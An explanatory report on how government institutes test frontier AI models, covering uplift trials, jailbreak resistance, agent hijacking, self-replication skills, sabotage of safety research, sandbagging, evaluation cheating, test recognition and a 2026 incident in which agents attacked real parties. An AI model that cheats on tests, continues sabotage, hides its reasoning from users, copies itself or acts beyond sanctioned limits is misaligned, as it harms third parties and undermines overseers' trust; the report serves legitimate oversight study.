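The control group gets the same task and the same amount of time, but no model. Keeping this group from using AI is harder than it used to be, because search engines now give AI-written answers and participants may have a chatbot on their phones. Researchers can instead compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small trial of the method, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4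 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This comparison measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one, but not the benefit of either over working alone.

The task has to resemble the dangerous one without being dangerous, so a biology study might use a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. Researchers also decide in advance what counts as success. Ideally, the people who grade the work don't know which group produced it.

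In an example with invented numbers, 200 volunteers have two days to write a plan for growing a harmless virus, 100 with a model's help and 100 with only the internet. Experts judge that 45 plans from the model group would work, against 20 from the internet group. The uplift is 25 percentage points, and the model has a little more than doubled the success rate.

Researchers often report such results as odds, which are successes divided by failures. In the example, the odds are 45/55, or about 0.82, with the model and 20/80, or 0.25, without it. The ratio of the two is about 3.3, which sounds more dramatic than "a little more than doubled" but describes the same result.

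UK AISI's best-known result in biology is an odds ratio, which doesn't show how often people succeeded. People without expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. If only 2% had succeeded, it would mean about 9%. A government should find the first case much more alarming.

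Producing a virus also takes much more than a feasible protocol. In the summer of 2025, researchers from the non-profit Active Site and elsewhere ran a trial in which 153 novices worked through laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models did not detectably help novices complete the whole procedure, although those who had them did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks.

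*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that text can't teach laboratory skills. Models from 2026 did better, so the trial's reassuring result may have been out of date before most people read it, though somebody would have to repeat the laboratory work to be sure. UK AISI's own laboratory studies are more worrying. Novices succeeded at some hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But that may be because persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.

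Even a perfect trial would cover only part of a real attack. The volunteers are not trying to hurt anyone, and the researchers give them their materials and equipment. An attacker has to get these secretly, but can spend months on the work and hire someone who knows more.

The number of stages matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and a model raises the chance of success at each from 20% to 45%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five rises nearly sixtyfold, from 0.03% to 1.8%. But if the model can't help with one of the stages, and almost nobody gets past it alone, the overall chance stays close to zero. A trial of a single stage can therefore make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

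### The strength of safeguards

If a model has dangerous knowledge, the risk depends a lot on how hard that knowledge is to extract. Experts test this by posing as attackers and trying to get past the model's safeguards. A successful method is called a jailbreak, and one that works on many different harmful requests is a universal jailbreak.

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

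The comparison is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder if they try, but it doesn't show that they generally have. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute found that other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to get through. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some very recent systems. How well a system resisted attack seemed to depend mostly on how much money and work the company had put into its defences.

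Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of the danger. A novice would probably need much longer than the institute's staff, and might not be able to use the answer or notice if it was wrong. But attackers can automate the work. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If criminals acquire a similar technique, seven hours of an expert's time will no longer be much of an obstacle.

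Developers often fix their systems after such tests, so a published weakness may no longer exist. These fixes help the public but make the published figures hard to apply to the current product.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse and turn off any filters, and the developer can't repair that copy afterwards. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

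### The hijacking of agents

An agent that handles someone's email reads text written by strangers. If one of them writes "forward the last ten messages to this address", the agent may mistake this for an instruction from its owner. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and the owner may never know.

To test for this, evaluators build a simulated office with email, files and a calendar. They give the agent an ordinary job, plant hostile text in something it will have to read, and check whether it carries out the attacker's instructions. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) ran this test on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the best existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time.

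The model was the same in both tests, so a low score may only mean that the testers' attacks were poor. Real attackers can also send as many emails as they like. When the US institute's testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

That model is now old, and developers have worked on the problem since. But there is little reason to expect greater capability alone to make agents safer. UK AISI used attacks from a public agent-security competition to compare models' resistance with their scores on a scientific reasoning test. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

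CAISI found larger differences between developers. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran harmful software. This is a good reason not to give that model access to a company's email, but a test of the model alone can't show how a finished product would behave, because a careful business would add its own checks.

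### Autonomy

Testers study some harms that need no human attacker. An agent might copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, acquire money, and become difficult to switch off. UK AISI's RepliBench tests the skills this would take, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting a server. AISI followed results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

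The tasks are simplified, and an agent in the real world would have to complete many of them in a row without anyone noticing. Models were good at the early steps, obtaining money and computers, but much worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

RepliBench measures whether a model could do these things if someone asked it to. In 2025 the institute reported no sign of a model trying to copy itself without being asked. The behaviour of unsupervised agents became a more practical concern in 2026. In July, during a routine cyber test at the institute, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on.

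The test itself may partly explain why the agent broke the rules. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports the institute's view that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, which is hard to attribute to the task's difficulty or a badly written test.

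AISI has since built simulations to look for the same behaviour where it can't hurt anyone. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A simulation can show that a model has the tendency, but it is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary office work, where few tasks are nearly impossible and few agents have hacking tools.

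### Willingness to undermine safety work

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, including research on making later models safe. If a model quietly did that safety research badly, its successors might be more dangerous and nobody would know why. Testers therefore want to know whether models would sabotage the research.

UK AISI's latest published results come from a collaboration with Anthropic, which supplied two models before their release. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the institute tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios where they acted as researchers inside an AI company. It found no case of a model starting to sabotage the work. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, also almost never refused to help with safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues,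 2026) reports that some models had often refused in an earlier round.

The results were less reassuring when the institute gave a model a task that another model had apparently begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview went along with sabotage that the earlier record had openly discussed, its private reasoning disagreed with its account to the user in 65% of cases. The institute doesn't know why this figure was so much higher than the 5% to 8% it found for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

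The 7% comes from an artificial situation, so it isn't the chance that Mythos Preview will sabotage a real project. A company might never put a model in that situation, although a business that passes work between several models could do so by accident. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 may matter more, because it suggests that this behaviour doesn't simply increase with each new release. The study covered only one company's models, so it doesn't show whether competitors' models would do better or worse.

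The biggest doubt is whether the reassuring result reflects how the models usually behave. When the institute asked them whether a scenario was a test or real use, all four could reliably tell. A model won't necessarily think about this while working unless asked, but if it does, it might behave better than usual.

AISI has the same difficulty with sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Models can do this convincingly when told to. To see whether they also did it unprompted, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that planned to underperform without writing it down.

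### Censorship and foreign influence

A chatbot that millions of people consult could sway their beliefs about history or politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. Two months later, in the same evaluation that covered hijacking, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models.

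Counting misleading answers requires someone to decide which answers are correct. That is easy enough for a question about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. It is harder for the status of Taiwan, where governments disagree about law as well as fact. In this case, one government was also evaluating a rival country's product. A matching test of how far American models repeat the US government's positions would be a useful check on the method. A count of narratives also doesn't measure whether they changed any reader's mind.

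UK AISI studied that last problem by measuring participants' political attitudes before and after conversations with different models. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training in persuasion made more difference than size, and it could make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger one. A foreign government with a modest budget could therefore train an open model to argue for its side. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

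Ordinary use looks less alarming so far. In the institute's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had asked one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who used a search engine. But the experiment didn't test deliberately biased chatbots, so it doesn't show how those would affect users.

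### China's content tests

China makes acceptable political content a condition of entering the market. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications.

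The standard lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. Companies must build three banks of test questions and meet a pass mark on a sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
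| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The third question bank stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China. The bank must include questions about the country's political system, history and culture, and the chatbot must answer nearly all of them. Developers therefore have to train their models to discuss these subjects in an approved way, which probably explains some of what CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

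Companies can run the tests themselves or hire someone else to run them, and the authorities may then test the chatbot with their own questions. Unlike the British and American institutes, the authorities can keep a chatbot off the market if it fails. A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000, which would be far too many if the questions were about making weapons.

The standard also has no equivalent of a cyber range or an uplift study, so a model could pass all three parts and still be an excellent hacker. Chinese officials do acknowledge such dangers in their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the test a company must pass to launch a chatbot is still mostly about what the chatbot tells its users.

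## How a test is run and its scores turned into a finding

Testers make dozens of choices before a test begins, and many of them affect the score. In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, which is draft advice on these choices. It covers only benchmark tests that a computer runs and marks. CAISI explains in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that the advice grew partly out of its work with American AI companies.

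### From a question to a score

Suppose a government laboratory wants to know how well a new model can work out why a chemistry experiment failed. It has 400 questions with written answers, and it follows the steps CAISI recommends.

The testers first write down what they want to measure and what the result is for. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, describes this as a central recommendation of the draft. The testers should look for the model's best performance if the laboratory wants to warn ministers about what a determined criminal could get out of it, but typical performance matters more if the laboratory wants to buy the model for its own chemists.

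Next, the testers check that the questions measure the right skill. A model that has memorised chemistry textbooks may describe every reaction correctly but fail to identify a dirty flask as the reason an experiment failed. The questions must also be hard enough, because a test on which every recent model gets 95% can't show which model is best. If the questions have been online for a year, the models may have trained on the answers.

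The testers then settle the protocol, which covers the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, how much computing power it gets and how they will mark its answers. Whether to allow internet access is one of the biggest decisions, since a model that can search the web may find the answers there. Giving the model more time to reason usually raises its score but also makes the test more expensive.

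Testers also have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. Doing so may be unfair, because the prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. *Best Practice* (2026), issued in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends marking all models identically but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

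The network's guidance builds on the American draft and adds most on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its abilities. Testers try different prompts and settings and keep whatever works. If they do this on the questions they later report, they may end up with a prompt that works well only on those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Testers experiment by hand on a few, tune their prompts on 70% to 80%, and don't look at the remaining 20% to 30% until they finish tuning. The network treats these percentages as a rule of thumb. The laboratory might divide its 400 questions into sets of 4, 296 and 100. This is wasteful, since three-quarters of the questions never count towards the result.

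Testers run a small trial before the full test to catch bugs while they are easy to fix. They ask each question several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even with its randomness setting at zero. They also record which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform noticeably differently on two hosts. A second language model marks the answers against a written guide, and human chemists mark a sample to check its marking.

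Someone then has to read what the model did, because a model that refuses a question, or whose software crashes, gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which researchers read 6,390 records of agents at work and found both problems. The network wants testers to keep complete records, including those of the model that did the marking, and to label trial runs.

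CAISI wants testers to report the result with its margin of error and to claim no more than the test supports. A score of 50% on these questions doesn't mean the model is half as good as a chemist. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, but NIST researchers had taken up part of that problem in February.

### What a score of 50% means

Suppose the model always solves 50 of the laboratory's 100 final questions and never solves the other 50. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) would put the model's benchmark accuracy at exactly 50%. Running the same test again would produce the same score, so this figure has no uncertainty.

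The laboratory, however, cares about failed experiments in general. Keller and colleagues call a model's performance on all questions similar to those in the benchmark its generalized accuracy. The 100 questions are only a sample of these, and a different 100 might have been easier. The usual estimate of the error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. With half the scores at 1 and half at 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the estimated error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 5 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 10 points, so the model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving that margin would require four times as many questions.

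Repeating the questions wouldn't reduce the margin of error for a model that always gets the same half of them right. It would for a model that has an even chance on every question, whose margin falls to about 3 points if it tries each one ten times. A chemist could learn which problems to give the first model but couldn't tell when to trust the second, even though both score about 50%.

Real benchmarks show the same contrast in a milder form. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one set, about small tables of data, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. In the other, about whether arguments were logically valid, the models' answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone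 is therefore not enough, and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. This seems right for agents that act without supervision, since a business can plan around a known weakness more easily than around an unpredictable one.

To separate these sources of variation, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields. In its simplest form it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

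log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that the AI model solves the question. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two units lower, about 12%. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger pool. That is what lets testers draw conclusions about questions they haven't asked.

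Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading models and three well-known benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple average's, often with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on assumptions about the questions. These assumptions may be wrong, but the method provides some ways to check them.

It also showed that the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, barely predicted which questions were hard for the models. Either the labels were poor or different things are hard for models than for people. If the second explanation is right, a model that passes an exam written for doctoral students may lack abilities that any student who passed it would have.

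Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A purchasing department that buys the top-ranked model may therefore be paying for a lead that would disappear on a different set of questions.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how quickly a government body can make such a comparison. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed the assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July.

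The centre didn't need Z.ai's help because GLM-5.2 is open-weight. It downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version, which seemed to be the one Z.ai offers its own customers, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that compression hadn't made the model much worse. It reached the American models through cloud services. For the ability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off.

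The centre covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. Its main results, in percentages, were these:

| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks from known browser flaws | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: capture the flag | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
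| SWE-Bench Verified: repair software | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics contest | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The scores measure different kinds of success. A model either passes or fails a capture-the-flag task, but ExploitBench gives partial credit. It presents the model with 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and grades how powerful an attack the model builds from each.

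The science and mathematics tests barely separate the models, because all score near the top. On mathematics, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. No two of the models differed by that much on any of the three mathematics contests.

The practical tasks show larger gaps. GLM-5.2's 39% on capture the flag has a standard error of 2.9 points, so its 95% margin is a little under 6 points, and GPT-5.5's 71% is far outside it. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored much closer together. GLM-5.2 was ahead on six of the eight benchmarks used to test both, but five of those leads were about as large as chance alone might produce. The sixth was on capture the flag, where CAISI had tested DeepSeek's model on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest. The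 scores don't support a stronger claim than CAISI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

CAISI combined many scores into one using the equation above, in which ability minus difficulty gives the log-odds of success. It fitted the equation to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, including some older benchmarks that aren't in the table. It then set the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 10, and a 200-point increase multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, so a model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.16 and a chance of 3.16/4.16, or about 76%. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 26% of the time.

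On this scale, GLM-5.2 was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. In hacking, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The Chinese model was therefore about six months behind the best public American models overall and about four months behind in hacking. Z.ai had compared GLM-5.2's coding with that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench its model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

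For the safeguards and security tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on to match what the public gets. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, although it had never refused to build attacks when the task gave no malicious reason. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what it would achieve. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether they would have helped an attacker.

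GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. When an automated system generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other Chinese models did, but not as long as the American ones.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI had used much the same method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It gave that model 800 points on its scale, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, each with a 95% margin of 27 or 28 points. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over DeepSeek's model means it should solve about 76% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them.

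These predictions assume that a more able model is more likely to succeed at every task, but the scores don't fit that assumption very well. DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and much worse on abstract reasoning, capture the flag and PortBench. Someone who mainly wanted help with mathematics would see no gap. The headline figure of eight months is an average across subjects that CAISI chose and weighted equally. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the published results, may therefore have counted for as much as the three mathematics contests together.

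CAISI drew a two-month lag from DeepSeek's own data, but the company's stated claim was more modest. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as admitting a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". Both accounts can be accurate, since CAISI compared benchmark scores and DeepSeek was summing up its position in words. Still, someone who read only CAISI's page would think the company had claimed more than it did. The real disagreement is between CAISI's estimate of eight months and DeepSeek's of three to six, and other estimates of the American lead were around seven.

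One of CAISI's charts also deserves some suspicion. It sets benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which its model looks competitive, beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which the model lags, and it leaves out the CAISI tests on which the model did well. CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it rigged the eight-month estimate but does little to justify the chart's selection of tests. The omitted scores are in a table on the same page, so CAISI wasn't hiding them.

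AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking gives some independent support, since the two institutes used different tasks. But the estimate covers only one subject and is based on the same two Chinese models, and the institutes work closely together.

A buyer might care more about cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model of similar ability and price, and found DeepSeek's cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out what a customer would spend on failed attempts.

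### Limits on computing

An agent working on a hard task may read and write millions of tokens, which cost money. Testers therefore set a limit, after which an unfinished task counts as a failure. The limit used to be harmless because older agents soon got stuck and mostly repeated the same mistakes when given more tokens, as the AI Security Institute explains in earlier work with the security company Irregular.

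Newer agents keep making progress when given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of leading models with a range of token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. Under AISI's earlier limit of 2.5 million, they would have looked too hard for any model. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model got through it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

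Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The higher limit also made the trend in progress among models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra computing. A low limit therefore most distorts measurements of the strongest models on the longest tasks, which are the measurements a government most needs to get right.

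CAISI's comparisons may have the same weakness. It allowed each agent 1 million tokens on capture the flag and PortBench, but counted text the model had to reread at only a small fraction of the rate for text it wrote. The limit is therefore looser than it sounds and can't be compared directly with AISI's. CAISI reported each model's score at a single budget, so readers can't tell whether the scores were still rising when the tests stopped. If American models would have gained more from extra computing, as AISI's results suggest newer models do, the real gap between them and GLM-5.2 is larger than the assessment shows.

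A larger computing budget doesn't improve scores on every test. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see if it works. The institute now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of large runs from small ones. It has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing saved where the result is still uncertain.

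### Cheating

An agent can also reach a task's goal by a shortcut that breaks the task's rules or goes outside its scope. AISI calls this cheating, a term that doesn't imply the model meant to deceive anyone. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests without being prompted to.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because AISI used another language model to spot the attempts and it may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods strongly affect how often its models cheat,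 which suggests that developers could reduce the cheating.

If a model cheats on a task and nobody notices, it gets credit for an ability it may not have. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks legitimately and cheats successfully on another 10%. Its score is 50%, and a government may restrict a model that is less dangerous than it looks, or buy one that is less useful. AISI reads the records by hand before publishing, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. This is reassuring about clumsy cheating but can't rule out skilful cheating. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

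Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI questioned models about their attempts, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not much better evidence, because they often cheated without mentioning it. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

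The American centre, CAISI, has also studied cheating, and the international network refers testers to its work. The network advises testers to cut off internet access unless the task needs it, isolate the test from other systems, and have a language model search the records for signs of cheating. Human reviewers should then check a sample of what it finds. In its draft, CAISI treats cheating as something to plan for when designing a test. This is sensible because testers who discover it afterwards may have to discard their results, a serious loss for a team with only a few weeks' access to an unreleased model.

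### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave unusually well, and testers leave more clues than they realise. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform, after taking some steps to conceal from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of a staff member, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

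The network advises testers to report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could have affected the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often that happens. Making the test more realistic helps, but the easiest way to do that for a hacking test is to connect it to the real internet, which is risky.

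### When agents act outside the test

AISI had done that in July 2026, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. The institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Testers had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

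Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its 43 runs. That isn't a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. The runs therefore weren't independent, so the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply. A badly written prompt had also led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

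The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project, and it failed because the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no lasting harm. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring.

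AISI stresses that its agents did not escape from their enclosure, because AISI had given them internet access. OpenAI's models did escape from theirs before they broke into Hugging Face. That incident renewed scrutiny of how people test AI, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A stronger enclosure might have stopped OpenAI's models, but it would not have stopped AISI's agents.

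Cutting off the internet would be safer, but an agent without its usual tools may look less capable than it is. As a compromise, AISI will limit agents to the connections a task needs, require staff to justify internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and check that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. The institute is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, so some older results could need correction.

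American agencies responded to that summer's incidents with joint guidance in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by NIST, NSA and CISA with help from CAISSI, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026), which are the models government testers most want to see.

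The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI had never told its agents not to deceive strangers on the internet, because it hadn't thought it necessary, so they would have broken no rule under a definition that covered only explicit limits. Actions by an agent that an attacker has hijacked don't count, because the attacker instructed it.

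Under the guidance, organisations should install technical controls and prepare their staff before a test. During it, they should watch for unexpected activity and make sure their monitoring works and nobody can tamper with it. If something goes wrong, they should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and strengthen the enclosure before starting again. They should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and publish what they can.

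An agency that follows this advice may lose much of its time with a model. If testers have 30 days before a release and spend ten investigating an incident and rebuilding the enclosure, they will probably have to drop some planned tests. They will be under the most pressure to restart early just after a model has shown that it needs more careful handling.

It is also unclear who should answer for the damage. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. A government test adds the testing agency as another party. In AISI's case, Anthropic had trained the model, but AISI had switched off the model's filters and connected it to the internet.

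## How agencies test companies' systems on data the companies never see

NIST's older tests carry little of that risk. For years before it had a centre for frontier models, NIST ran companies' software on data the companies had never seen and published the scores under their names. The tester keeps these data, called sequestered data, secret so that nobody can train on them. The method suits face recognition well. In July 2026 NIST began applying it to general AI models, and CAISI is looking for a way to use it on models that their owners won't hand over.

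### Why the data have to be secret

Public tests are usually on the internet, often with their answers, so a model trained on them can answer questions correctly from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without dishonesty. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to a student accidentally seeing the exam paper.

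Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field, and its training data included the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions. It gets those 30 right, plus about 42 of the other 70, and scores about 72. Memorization raised its score by about 12 points, but testers can't tell that from the score alone.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of how common and how serious test contamination is. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they checked. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination raises scores more for larger models, so a contaminated test can exaggerate a large model's lead over a small one even if both have seen the same questions.

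Even if a company never saw a test's questions, it could get a flattering score by entering as many versions of its system as it liked and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which found that one leading developer had privately entered 27 versions of a model and published the best result. This kind of trial and error is very slow in NIST's main face recognition tests, because each developer can submit only once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

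Secrecy also prevents a company that scores badly from checking the test for mistakes, and government records do contain some. In one of NIST's face collections, about 1,000 of the 350,000 people are listed under both sexes, because of typing errors or because they changed their recorded sex.

### How the face recognition evaluation works

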